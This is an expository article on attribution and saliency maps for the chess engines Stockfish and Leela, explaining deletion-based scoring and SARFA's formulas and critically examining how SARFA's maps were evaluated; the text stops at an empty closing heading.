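# Saliency and attribution maps for chess engines, and what happens when the flagged pieces are changed

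## How chess engines decide, and what an attribution map claims

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and returns a move, usually with an evaluation, which is a number for how good the position is. Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero (Leela) are two of the strongest engines, and both are open source. Both use neural networks to evaluate positions. These networks are functions with a very large number of parameters whose values come from training on millions of positions. No programmer wrote down why such a network rates one position above another, so a player who wonders why the engine recommends giving up a rook gets only a move and a score.

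An attribution map, or saliency map, is an attempt to explain an engine's move or evaluation. It gives each piece or square a score meant to measure how much it contributed, and programs typically display the scores as shading on the board. Researchers borrowed the idea from image classification, where each pixel gets a score. To shade a bishop darkly is to claim that the bishop partly caused the engine's output. What would make this claim true depends on how the engine produces its output, and Stockfish and Leela do this quite differently.

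### Stockfish: a search over many cheap evaluations

Stockfish tries a move, then the replies to it, then the replies to those, and evaluates the position at the end of each line. It carries these evaluations back towards the current board, taking the highest wherever White is to move and the lowest wherever Black is, and plays the move with the best result. This procedure is called minimax. According to the project's FAQ, Stockfish searches to a depth of one half-move (one player's turn), then two, then three, and a mate in five needs depth nine. A search that looked at every move would get no further than about depth eight to ten. Stockfish gets much further by leaving unpromising branches for a later pass, searching doubtful ones to a shallower depth, and following forcing moves such as checks beyond the nominal depth. At high depths, version 15.1 considered on average about 1.5 moves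 per half-move, out of the 20 to 40 usually available. Because it is so selective, Stockfish sometimes finds a short mate long after a full search would have.

The evaluations at the ends of the lines used to come from a formula that chess experts wrote by hand. Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, lists its thirteen terms, including material, mobility, king safety and passed pawns, which the program added up. In *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* (August 2020), the Stockfish developers announced an alternative, a small neural network trained on the evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth. Stockfish removed the handwritten formula in version 16.1 and a secondary, smaller network in version 19, released on 5 September 2026 (Stockfish, 2026). An attribution map of Stockfish therefore explains a search plus either a sum of human chess concepts, if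 the version predates August 2020, or a trained network, if the version is current.

The network is small enough to run on an ordinary processor in under a microsecond. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18 could search over 500 million positions per second.

Stockfish reports its evaluation in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), but its developers have rescaled the score so that +1.00 corresponds to a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, while 0.00 means a nearly certain draw. If removing a knight lowers the score by 300 centipawns, the drop therefore doesn't represent three pawns' worth of material.

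### Leela: a large network, then a tree

Leela follows the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its network is far larger than Stockfish's and needs more computation per position. In Pálsson's comparison, AlphaZero examines about 20,000 positions per move, against Stockfish's 20 million.

The network's input is a stack of 8×8 grids, called planes, with one cell per square. Twelve planes record the pieces, one for each type and side. The plane for the mover's pawns, for instance, holds a 1 on every square with such a pawn and a 0 everywhere else. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a 2024 study of Leela without its search, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues point out that the planes distinguish "own" from "opponent" pieces instead of White from Black, and that the software turns the board so that the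 side to move is always at the same end. A thirteenth plane marks repeated positions. The input includes the same thirteen kinds of plane for each of the seven preceding half-moves, plus eight planes for castling rights and similar facts. Leela Chess Zero's developers give the total as 112 planes in *Neural network topology*. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, describe much the same information as 21 planes for each of eight positions.

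The earlier positions make it harder to test an attribution map. If an experimenter removes a knight from the current board, it still stands on the seven older boards, so the experimenter has to decide what to put on those. Jenner and colleagues tried blank histories, copies of the current position, and invented histories. In most cases Leela's output barely changed, but in some it changed a lot, for reasons they could not identify. They eventually retrained the network until it behaved the same with or without a history, and the retrained version played as well as the original.

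The network computes two main outputs from this input. The policy is a probability for each legal move. The value is an expected result, which Leela expresses as separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. For the search, the program turns these three probabilities into a single number, Q. In the simplest version, Q is the win probability minus the loss probability, so it runs from −1 to 1. A further output estimates how many moves the game will still last. Older Leela networks were convolutional, the type common in image recognition, but the project has since moved to transformers, the type behind language models.

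The network could play on its policy alone, but the full engine uses it to steer a tree search, which the developers set out in Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*. The search keeps a tree of positions with the current one at the root. Each "visit" starts at the root and follows moves down to a position that the tree does not yet contain. The network evaluates that position, and the program averages the result into the Q of every position along the path. At each step down, the search takes the move with the highest value of

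$$Q + c \cdot P \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N_{total}}}{1+N}$$

where P is the policy's probability for the move, N the number of visits the move has had, N_total the number its parent position has had, and c a constant. The second term favours moves that the policy likes and the search has neglected. When the search ends, Leela plays the move with the most visits, which need not be the one with the highest Q.

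An example with invented figures shows how the search can choose a different move from the one the policy favors. Suppose c is 2, the policy gives a quiet move 50% and a winning sacrifice 2%, the quiet move's Q stays at 0.10, and an unvisited move has a Q of 0, as in AlphaZero (Leela uses a somewhat more pessimistic rule). After 36 visits, all to the quiet move, the quiet move scores 0.10 + 0.16 = 0.26 and the sacrifice 0.24. A few visits later the sacrifice overtakes it and gets its first visit. If the network then rates the resulting position at −0.8, because a queen is about to be captured, the search will not return to the sacrifice until the root has had roughly 2,100 visits. With the same network, Leela plays the quiet move on a small search budget and can find the win on a larger one.

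### What there is to explain

An attribution map of Leela can therefore explain the network alone or the network together with its search, and the two maps may highlight different pieces. The network plays well even without search. Jenner and colleagues cite an online account that used only the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network and reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess, far better than most amateurs though below the best humans. But an explanation of the policy does not explain a move that the policy rated at 2% and the search found. The gap between network and engine is wider in Stockfish. Its network's evaluation of the current position is one of millions, and the score Stockfish reports comes from positions many moves ahead. A map computed from a single run of that network describes a quantity that the full engine hardly uses by itself.

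An engine's choice of move and its evaluation of a position also need separate explanations. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a position in which Stockfish, then still using its handwritten formula, plays a bishop to b6 and traps Black's queen and rook. A white knight on a4 protects the bishop, while White's own queen, on d1, has no part in the tactic. Removing that queen lowers White's evaluation sharply, but by about the same amount whichever move White chooses, so the queen matters greatly for the evaluation and hardly at all for the choice. If the knight is removed instead, the move to b6 no longer works, while the other moves keep most of their value. A map that scores pieces by the change in evaluation will highlight the queen and mislead a reader who takes it as an explanation of the bishop move.

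Any such map is also local, meaning that it concerns one position. Pálsson distinguishes a queen's importance in a given position from its average value, and a low score for one is weak evidence about the other.

### Taking pieces off the board

What Puri and colleagues did to the queen and the knight is an intervention: a deliberate change, either to the position or to the network's internal state, made to see what the engine then does. The simplest intervention is deletion, which takes one piece off the board and asks the engine again. If f(s) is some output of the engine for position s, and s₋ᵢ is the same position without piece i, then the deletion effect of that piece is

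$$\Delta_i = f(s) - f(s_{-i}).$$

The attribution depends on the choice of f, which can be the evaluation, the policy's probability for one move, or the Q-value of that move (the expected result of playing it). Each can come from the network alone or from a search. Many attribution methods build on this subtraction. SARFA, by Puri and colleagues, compares a deletion's effect on the chosen move with its effect on the other moves. Shapley values average a piece's contribution over many partly filled boards.

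Deletion cannot be applied to kings, and it can produce illegal positions. The Stockfish developers warn that their engine may crash on such positions. If the deleted piece is the one that was going to move, the move under study no longer exists. More fundamentally, Hammersborg and Strümke argue that adding or removing a single piece is likely to change the nature of a chess position drastically, so it is hard to isolate what that piece contributed to the original.

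Chess is nevertheless a convenient test bed for methods meant to show what a trained network relies on, because its rules are exact and determine what can follow from any position. An experimenter can also edit a position one piece at a time without any hidden factors changing too.

### Three meanings of "important"

The word "important" covers at least three properties of a piece, and a made-up position shows that they don't always go together. White has the king on g1, queen on e2, rook on e1, bishop on d3, knight on a3 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has the king on g8, queen on b6, rook on a8, bishop on b7, knight on a5 and pawns on f7, g7 and h6. Material is level and White is to move. White plays the queen to e8 with check, and Black's only legal reply is to take it with the rook. White's rook recaptures with mate because it covers f8 and h8, Black's own pawns block f7 and g7, and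 the bishop on d3 guards h7.

A strong player asked to mark the important pieces will mark the white queen, rook and bishop. They will probably mark the black rook too, because it is Black's only guard of the back rank and the reason White has to give up the queen. For a human expert, the important pieces are the ones they would mention when explaining the position to a pupil.

Deletion gives a different list.

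| Piece removed | Is queen to e8 still the right move? | Result with correct play |
|---|---|---|
| White bishop, d3 | No, the king escapes to h7 | White no longer has the mate |
| Black pawn, g7 | No, the king escapes to g7 | White no longer has the mate |
| Black rook, a8 | Yes | Mate in one instead of two |
| White knight, a3 | Yes | Mate in two, as before |

The bishop is on both lists. Many annotators would pass over the g7 pawn because it belongs to the losing side and doesn't move, but it is as necessary as the bishop. The black rook is central to the human account but has no effect on the choice of move. Without it, the queen still goes to e8 and mates at once. The result also depends on the type of intervention. If the bishop moves from d3 to c2, it still guards h7 and the mate stands. If it moves to f1, the mate fails, although White has lost no material. The bishop therefore matters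 here because of the diagonal it controls. Deletion cannot separate this from the bishop's material value, because it removes the diagonal and three pawns' worth of material together.

These answers hold for perfect play, which an engine with enough search reproduces here. The network alone may give different ones. Deleting the idle knight on a3 would probably lower its value output, since White would be a piece down, and a map made from that output would highlight a piece that has no bearing on the win.

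A map of pieces may also miss information the network uses to compute its output. Leela's transformer keeps a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares, including the empty ones. In this position, some of the information that decides the move might be stored on e8 or h7, which have no piece to delete and no entry in the map. Jenner and colleagues give a real case in which White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook mates on h4. They used activation patching, which copies internal values from a run on a slightly altered position into the original run, and found that the values on the empty square h4 mattered a great deal in the middle of the network.

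Finding information inside a network does not show that the network uses it. Pálsson compared how accurately a chess concept can be read from an agent's internal values with how much the agent's play depended on that concept, and found only a moderate correlation. A map can also shade the right pieces and still mislead about the rest. Hammersborg and Strümke examined gradient-based maps of Leela that shaded pieces and squares that were important in the position, but thought it safe to assume that the network was also sensitive to the unshaded pieces.

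## Scoring a piece by deleting it: from early perturbation maps to SARFA

Deletion methods need only an engine's outputs, so they work on Stockfish. As Puri and colleagues point out, Stockfish's search is not differentiable, which rules out the gradient methods common in image classification. All deletion methods for chess run essentially the same loop, but they differ in which outputs they record and in the formula that turns those outputs into a score.

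1. Give the engine the original position, s, and record its outputs, such as the evaluation or the Q-value of every legal move. The move with the highest Q-value is the move to explain, written â.
2. Take one piece off the board and leave everything else as it was, including whose turn it is. Call the new position s′.
3. If s′ breaks the rules of chess, skip this piece.
4. Give the engine s′ with the same search settings and record the same outputs.
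5. Compute a score from the two sets of outputs and assign it to the square where the piece stood.
6. Put the piece back and repeat from step 2 with the next one.

The made-up position in which White sacrifices the queen on e8 and mates has sixteen pieces, including the two kings. The engine has to evaluate fifteen positions, the original and one for each of the fourteen pieces that can be removed. If the formula needs a Q-value for every legal move, each evaluation takes one search per move. With 30 legal moves per position and one second per search, the map takes seven and a half minutes.

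### Two scores from Atari games

The early scoring formulas came from work on video games. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) studied neural networks that had learned to play games such as Pong and Breakout from the screen image. Like Leela, each network had a policy output and a value output. The researchers blurred a small patch of the screen, measured how much the outputs changed, and repeated this at every fifth pixel. They chose a blur because a blank patch can add information as well as remove it. For example, pasting a grey square on a photograph might make an image classifier more confident that the photograph shows an elephant.

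At each point they computed one score for the value and one for the policy:

$$S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(V(s)-V(s')\big)^2 \qquad S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(s)-\pi_u(s')\rVert^2$$

V is the network's value, and π_u is its list of logits, the raw numbers (one per action) that the network converts into probabilities at the last step. The double bars mean that the changes in all the logits are squared and added up. The policy and value maps were kept separate, and the regions that mattered most to the policy were in general very different from those that mattered most to the value.

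Chess has no equivalent of a blur, because a knight either stands on f3 or doesn't. Removing the knight gives the engine a position in which White is a knight down, which is the kind of new information Greydanus and colleagues were trying not to introduce.

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, came closer to what a chess player would do, because they removed whole objects. Their program found the objects on the screen of Ms. Pac-Man, painted over each one in turn with the background colour, and computed

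$$S = Q(s,\hat a)-Q(s',\hat a).$$

This is the deletion effect with the Q-value of the chosen move as the output. Unlike the squared scores, it keeps its sign. A positive score means that removing the object lowers the Q-value, and a negative score means that removing it raises the Q-value. To test whether people could read such maps, the researchers asked 40 participants to judge whether a set of maps belonged to a video clip they had just watched. The participants were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is modest evidence that people can read the maps, but it is not evidence that the agent relied on the shaded objects.

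### Why an uninvolved queen lights up

In the position where Stockfish traps Black's queen and rook with a bishop move to b6, Puri and colleagues found that both earlier approaches mark White's idle queen on d1. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, describe the underlying ambiguity: a Q-value combines how good the situation is with how good the action is. The usual way to separate them is to write

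$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a),$$

where A, the advantage, is how much better or worse the action is than the general standard of the position. The score of Iyer and colleagues then splits into the change in V plus the change in the advantage of â. Without the d1 queen, V drops by roughly a queen and the advantage of the bishop move hardly changes. The score comes out at about nine pawns, all of it from V. The value score of Greydanus and colleagues consists of nothing but the change in V, squared, so the queen does even better there. Both scores will tend to shade any heavy piece of White's, in any position, whatever move White plays.

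The policy score does not use V, but it can still be high for the queen. Greydanus and colleagues computed it from logits, because these gave sharper maps, and logits can all shift by the same amount without changing any probability. Puri and colleagues restate the score with the policy vector itself. Stockfish has no policy output, so a policy has to be derived from its Q-values. If removing the queen lowers all of them by nine, the score is very large when the raw Q-values are used as logits, and zero when they are converted to probabilities first.

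The policy score adds up changes over all the moves, which produces a different error. In the same position, removing Black's pawn on c6 makes another bishop move, to b4, more attractive but doesn't change the Q-value of the move to b6. The score marks the pawn because the policy changes, although the pawn has no part in the tactic.

Huber and colleagues found a related weakness in the original Atari version. They replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, reasoning that a map of what the network had learned should change a great deal. The blur-based maps depended less on the output layer's weights than maps from a simpler method that blacks out patches. The output layer turns the network's internal values into preferences between actions, so a map that depends fairly little on it is a doubtful guide to why the agent chose one action over another.

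### SARFA's formulas

Puri and colleagues designed SARFA to remove both errors by giving a piece a high score only if it is both specific and relevant. Specificity means that deleting the piece must hurt the chosen move more than the other moves, which should exclude the queen. Relevance means that the effect must not come from changes in the other moves, which is meant to exclude the c6 pawn.

For specificity they convert the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

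$$P(s,\hat a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}} \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a)$$

If a deletion lowers every Q-value by the same amount, the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor, so the share stays the same and Δp is zero. The sum includes only moves that are legal in both s and s′.

For relevance they drop the chosen move and compute shares among the rest, P_rem. They then measure how far the deletion has redistributed these shares, with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

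$$D=\sum_{a\neq\hat a}P_{rem}(s',a)\,\ln\frac{P_{rem}(s',a)}{P_{rem}(s,a)} \qquad K=\frac{1}{1+D}$$

D is zero when the other moves keep their shares and grows as the shares change. K is 1 when D is zero and falls toward 0 as D grows.

The score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities:

$$S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

A harmonic mean stays near the smaller of its two inputs. The idle queen has a Δp of 0 and a K of 1, so its score is 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5.

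### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose White has only three legal moves, A, B and C, with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0 in pawns. The engine plays A, whose softmax share is 0.67. Removing White's queen, which has nothing to do with any of the moves, lowers all three Q-values by 9. Removing instead a white piece that guards A's destination square lowers A to −1 and leaves B and C unchanged. Removing instead a black pawn that made B less effective raises B to 3 and leaves A and C unchanged.

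The table shows each score for these deletions. The value of a position is the Q-value of its best move, and the policy is the softmax of the Q-values.

| Deleted piece | A, B, C afterwards | Value score | Policy score | Drop in Q of A | Δp | K | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle queen | −7, −8, −9 | 40.5 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Guard | −1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 3 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.73 |
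| Pawn holding back B | 2, 3, 0 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

SARFA clearly improves on the older scores for the queen. The value score rates the queen 81 times as important as the guard, and the score of Iyer and colleagues rates it three times as important. SARFA puts the guard on top and the queen at zero. (With raw Q-values in place of probabilities, the policy score would be 121.5 for the queen and 4.5 for the guard.)

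Removing the pawn leaves the value of A unchanged and only makes B better. *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)*, the method's project page (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2020), uses the same situation to explain relevance. In its example, the c6 pawn is not relevant because removing it lowers the share of the bishop move to b6 only by making the move to b4 better. By that criterion the invented pawn should score close to zero, but SARFA gives it 0.55, three quarters of the guard's score. The simple drop in Q, which SARFA was meant to replace, correctly gives the pawn a score of zero.

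### Why the relevance term lets the pawn through

Δp measures how far A's lead over the other moves has shrunk, which can happen because A got worse or because the others got better. Softmax depends only on the differences between the moves' values, so it can't distinguish the two cases. Suppose a fourth deletion leaves A at 2 and raises B and C by three each, to 4 and 3. These are the values after deleting the guard (−1, 1 and 0) with three added to each, so SARFA gives this piece the same score as the guard, 0.73. The same property of softmax sets the queen's score to zero.

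That is often desirable. Suppose A traps a black knight and wins it. Deleting the knight raises the value of every other move by a knight's worth but does little for A, whose value already included winning it. A good explanation of A should mention the knight, and the project page lists Black's queen and rook as important in the b6 position because the bishop move exploits where they stand. But the formula then departs from the verbal definition given by Puri and colleagues, in which a piece should score low if deleting it alters the expected rewards of moves other than the chosen one. Deleting the trapped knight alters all of those rewards, yet the knight scores high because the other moves rise together, which leaves their shares among themselves unchanged and K at 1.

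K falls only when the deletion favours some of the other moves over the rest. Deleting the pawn does this because it frees only B. But K cannot fall far, because B already had 73% of the share among the two other moves. Even if B took nearly all of the remaining 27%, the divergence would only approach ln(1/0.73), or about 0.31, so K cannot go below 0.76. In the example K is 0.85, which lowers the pawn's score from 0.58, its value if K were 1, to 0.55. If the pawn had been holding B back more, its score would be higher. As B's new Q-value grows, Δp approaches 0.67 and the pawn's score approaches 0.71, almost as high as the guard's.

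Real positions offer more legal moves, so the relevance term can lower the score further. If there are 29 other moves and all are equally likely, each has a share of about 3.4%, and a deletion that makes one of them much stronger can push the divergence up to ln 29, or about 3.4. K then falls to about 0.23. In an invented example, let the chosen move have a Q-value of 6 and the 29 others 0, and let a deletion raise one of those to 9. The deleted piece would score 0.94 without the relevance term and 0.37 with it, which is much lower but still far from zero.

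The relevance term is strongest when deleting a piece frees a move that looked hopeless before, and weakest when the freed move was already the main rival. The second case is not rare, since strong players often hesitate between two candidate moves, and the pieces that decide between them are the ones whose scores matter most to someone reading the map. Puri and colleagues report that the c6 pawn stays unshaded in their example, which shows that the term can work in a real position, but not that it works whenever a piece holds back a rival move.

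When only one other move is legal, as when a check leaves just two replies, that other move has a share of 1 both before and after the deletion, so D is always 0 and the relevance term has no effect.

### The unit of the Q-values

Softmax responds to differences between Q-values in absolute terms, so the unit matters. Nothing about the position changes if one writes 2 pawns as 200 centipawns, but the SARFA scores do. Here are the same three deletions with all Q-values, before and after, divided by ten and multiplied by a hundred:

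| Q-values of A, B, C before deletion | Idle queen | Guard | Pawn holding back B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 200, 100, 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When evaluations are in centipawns, the best move takes almost the whole share, so the score only tests whether another of the original moves has overtaken it. A deletion that lowers A by 50 centipawns but leaves it in the lead scores 0. The pawn becomes indistinguishable from the guard, because B already holds almost the entire share among the other moves and cannot gain more. The relevance term also becomes erratic. If removing the guard sends A to −100 and also reverses the order of the other two, putting B at 0 and C at 100, the divergence jumps to about 100, K drops to about 0.01, and the guard scores 0.02 even though A depends on it.

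Values like Leela's Q are at the other end of the scale, running from −1 to 1, which makes softmax nearly flat. With 30 legal moves, a move that wins for certain gets a share of only 0.20 even if the other 29 all lose for certain, and no piece can score above 0.34. The ranking of pieces within one map may still hold, but a fixed threshold for "important" will not transfer from one engine to the other.

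Puri and colleagues put Q-values straight into the exponential without stating a unit or a conversion. They ran their chess experiments on Stockfish 10. An appendix also shows chess maps for an agent they call LeelaZero, but it links to the Go program of that name, so it is unclear which chess network produced those maps or what scale its Q-values were on. Stockfish reports a forced mate as a number of moves, so whoever computes the map has to decide how many pawns a mate is worth. That choice largely determines the scores in the position with the queen sacrifice on e8, where the deletions that matter turn a forced mate into an ordinary advantage or worse.

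A second gap in the published formula concerns deletions that make the chosen move stand out more, so that Δp is negative. The paper gives no rule for these. Suppose B depends on a white knight that A does not need, and removing the knight lowers B from 1 to −3. A's share rises from 0.67 to 0.88, Δp is −0.21, K is 0.48, and the formula yields −0.75, although Puri and colleagues define the score as lying between 0 and 1. When Δp and K cancel, the denominator is zero. With K at 0.4 and Δp at −0.5, the score is +4, which would rank a piece that A does not need as the most important on the board. Setting the score to 0 whenever Δp is negative would avoid these results, but it would also hide opposing pieces that were partly restraining the move, which a player explaining the move might well want to mention.

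### Pieces and squares that get no proper score

The loop has to skip the king, which is often central to a tactic, so any map of a mating attack made this way leaves out an important piece. *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations*, a thesis in the University of Debrecen's archive, can estimate the king's importance too because it moves pieces as well as deleting them. It adapts LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the engine's outputs on many altered positions.

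The rule against illegal positions also prevents the deletion of some pieces other than kings. With a white bishop on b5, a black knight on c6, the black king on e8 and nothing on d7, the knight is pinned, because moving it would expose the king. If White is to move and the experimenter deletes the knight, Black's king is in check on White's turn, which can never happen in a legal game. The loop has to skip the knight, so it is missing from the map, even though winning a pinned piece is among the most common tactics in chess.

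Deleting the moving piece leaves Q(s′, â) undefined, so the formulas give that piece no score. The published maps shade it anyway. In one tactical example, Stockfish sacrifices its queen on h7, and according to Puri and colleagues the map highlights the queen along with the rook and bishop that deliver mate. The maps must therefore use an additional rule to score the moving piece, but the paper does not include that rule.

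One option is to give the highest score to any piece whose deletion makes the chosen move illegal. In the position with the queen sacrifice on e8, this would give White's f2 pawn the same score as the queen, because the pawn blocks the diagonal between Black's queen on b6 and White's king on g1. Without it, White would be in check and could not play the queen to e8. The score is defensible, since the pawn does shield the king, but few players would list the pawn among the reasons for the sacrifice. Giving no score to such pieces would also leave the moving piece unscored. Pawn captures need a rule too. A pawn moves diagonally only to capture, so if the chosen move is a pawn taking a knight, deleting the knight makes the move illegal and leaves the knight without a defined score.

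SARFA compares only moves that are legal in both positions. When a deletion opens a file for a rook, the rook's new moves are therefore left out of the calculation, however strong they are. Δp can then be close to zero even though the engine would play one of those new moves in the altered position. A low SARFA score therefore does not guarantee that the engine would still choose the same move after the deletion.

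Puri and colleagues also acknowledge two limits of deleting one piece at a time. The method cannot score an empty square, though an open file or a vacant flight square may decide a game. It also overlooks redundancy. If two bishops guard the same square and either would be enough, deleting one changes little, so both may be scored as unimportant.

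## How SARFA's maps were checked, and how they were revised

Puri and colleagues tested SARFA quantitatively in three ways, all using chess. They compared its maps with pieces that strong players had marked, timed players solving puzzles with and without maps, and checked whether a map stays accurate when an unimportant piece is missing. The results favour SARFA over the two methods that came from Atari games, but they are only indirect evidence of whether Stockfish depended on the shaded pieces.

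### Agreement with strong players

To compare the maps with expert judgment, the researchers collected 100 puzzles, each with a single correct move, and asked three players rated above 2200 to mark the pieces important for playing it. A piece counted as important if at least two of the three marked it. Each method then scored every piece for that move, and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and measured how well they separated the important pieces from the others.

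The measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen marked piece scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, with ties counting half. SARFA reached 0.92, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In a position with five marked and fifteen unmarked pieces, an AUC of 0.92 means that about 69 of the 75 possible pairs of a marked and an unmarked piece are in the right order.

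The researchers also tried scoring pieces by Δp alone (how much the chosen move's share drops), by K alone (how little the other moves' shares change relative to one another), and by the average, the geometric mean and the smaller of the two. SARFA's harmonic mean agreed best with the experts. K, the relevance term, therefore improves the results on these puzzles, even though it failed to rule out a wrong pawn in the invented example with three moves. The choice of puzzles probably helps, because SARFA goes wrong most easily when removing a piece frees a move that was already nearly as good as the chosen one, and a puzzle with one correct move has no such alternative.

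Some of the 0.92 AUC is also easy to get. An expert will nearly always mark the piece that makes the move, and SARFA's published maps shade it too. If the expert marks five pieces out of twenty, a map that shades only the moving piece already has an AUC of 0.60. Shading one obvious target as well, such as the piece that the move captures, raises it to 0.70. Puri and colleagues compared SARFA with the methods of Greydanus and of Iyer but not with such a simple baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain from 0.5 to 0.92 comes from the formulas.

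The researchers write on the dataset's page, *Chess Saliency Dataset* (2020), that they used it to compare their method with "what experts actually pay attention to". The AUC does measure this, but it is different from what the engine depends on. In the made-up position with the queen sacrifice on e8, a map that correctly left Black's rook unshaded and shaded the pawn on g7 would probably lose points for both choices. Agreement with experts is still some evidence about the engine, because in a puzzle with one winning move the engine and the expert are both responding to the same tactical facts. This evidence gets weaker the more the engine's reasons can differ from the expert's, as they can in quiet positions, and the dataset consists of puzzles.

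### Whether the maps help people solve puzzles

The two versions of Puri and colleagues' paper report different numbers of players and puzzles in the player study. The first version, subtitled *Understanding Agent Actions Using Focused Feature Saliency*, reports fifteen players rated 1600 to 2000 and ten puzzles with an average difficulty of 1800. The conference version, which calls the method SARFA rather than "our approach", reports forty players and fifteen puzzles. In both versions, a player saw each puzzle either as a bare position or with one of three maps, and the researchers recorded whether the answer was correct and how long it took.

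| Map shown | Correct, first version | Average time, first version | Correct, conference version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s | 56.67% |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 52.95 s | 72.41% |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 37.48% | 60.23 s | 40.84% |
| Iyer and colleagues | 59.51% | 59.75 s | 24.60% |

In both versions, players did best with SARFA's maps, while the maps of Greydanus and colleagues hurt their performance. Puri and colleagues observed that these maps often confused players by highlighting several pieces unrelated to the tactic.

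The results for the maps of Iyer and colleagues are more puzzling. Puri and colleagues write that these maps highlight few pieces and are therefore "marginally better" than no map. That fits the first version of the paper, where players solved 59.51% of the puzzles with these maps and 56.67% with no map. The conference version keeps the sentence but gives the score with these maps as 24.60%, less than half the score with no map. The likeliest explanation is that the researchers updated the table and forgot to change the sentence. It is harder to explain why the same kind of map went from slightly helpful to much worse than no map.

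The percentages for no map and for SARFA are also identical in the two versions, to the second decimal. A study with four times as many answers would be very unlikely to reproduce them so exactly, so they were probably carried over from the original fifteen players. If so, the conference table compares answers from different groups, and the most interesting comparison, SARFA against no map, uses the smaller sample. Fifteen players and ten puzzles make 150 answers, or about 37 for each of the four conditions if the split was even. If the answers are treated as independent, a gain of 15.7 percentage points then has a 95% interval from about −6 to +37. With 150 answers per condition, as the conference design would give, the interval would be about +5 to +26. Puri and colleagues report no significance test in either version, so when *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov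 and colleagues, 2021) says the study found "a significant difference" in accuracy and time, the phrase is best read in its everyday sense.

The headline claim is that SARFA improves skilled players' accuracy "by nearly 25%" and cuts their time by 31% "over existing approaches". In the first version, the 31% is the time saved compared with having no map (52.95 seconds against 77.53). Compared with the two existing approaches, the saving is 11% and 12%. The accuracy figure is harder to trace. In the first version, SARFA is 24 percentage points above the average of the two existing approaches, which may be where the 25% comes from. The same calculation on the conference table gives 40 points. Compared with no map, the gain is 16 points, or 28% in relative terms.

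If the gain is real, the study shows that a SARFA map is a good hint. The researchers computed each map for a move that Stockfish had already found, so the map carries information about the solution. In the puzzle with the queen sacrifice on h7, a player who sees the queen, rook and bishop shaded has far fewer moves to consider. A trainer could shade the same pieces by hand without an engine, and shading only the moving piece would probably help as well. To credit SARFA's scores specifically, researchers would need a control group with that simpler shading.

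For teaching, a good hint may be enough. The project page calls the participants "expert" players, but they were club players rated 1600 to 2000, well below the experts who labelled the puzzles. Club players are a sensible audience for such a tool. Players who saw the wrong pieces shaded evidently trusted the shading, because they did worse than players who saw no shading. Any attribution map could mislead people who can't check it themselves.

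### Stability when an unimportant piece goes missing

The robustness check comes closest to an experiment on the engine. Puri and colleagues took each of the 100 labelled puzzles, removed one random piece that the experts had not marked, recomputed the SARFA map and measured its agreement with the experts' labels again. They repeated this with a random piece that SARFA had rated unimportant. The AUC was 0.92 both times, the same as on the original positions.

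This is reassuring, because a method whose map changed completely whenever an uninvolved piece was removed would be useless for explanation. However, the AUC depends only on whether marked pieces outrank unmarked ones, so it can stay the same while the maps change. Some stability also follows from how SARFA works when the removed piece had a low score. A low score usually means that deleting the piece barely changed the chosen move's share, so the new map starts from much the same numbers as the old one.

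The exceptions to look for are redundant pieces, such as two bishops that guard the same square. If one is removed, the other becomes essential, and the new map should shade it darkly. In a position with fifteen unflagged pieces, removing one at random would remove one of those bishops about one time in seven. Over 100 puzzles, only a few of which have such a pair, the effect would disappear in the average. A test for redundancy would remove pieces in pairs or deliberately choose positions that contain redundant pieces.

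Puri and colleagues removed only pieces that a person or SARFA had judged unimportant, and they looked at the new map without reporting whether Stockfish still played the same move. Testing the flagged pieces would mean removing or moving them, counting how often the engine changes its move, and comparing that with the count for unflagged pieces. None of the three checks does this, so the paper contains no confirmation rate. Some of the data must already have existed, because computing a SARFA score requires the Q-values after every deletion, which show whether another of the original moves has overtaken the chosen one. For Atari agents, Huber and colleagues did test how faithful their maps were to the agent by degrading the input, alongside tests with randomised network weights.

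The paper's last piece of support is a single example, chosen by the people who designed the method. They drew a map for each of the top three moves in one position. The pawn on g7 is shaded in the map for a queen move to d4, which protects it, but not in the other two. This shows that the map depends on the move it explains, whereas a map built from the value of the whole position would be the same for all three moves.

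### Other engines and other kinds of position

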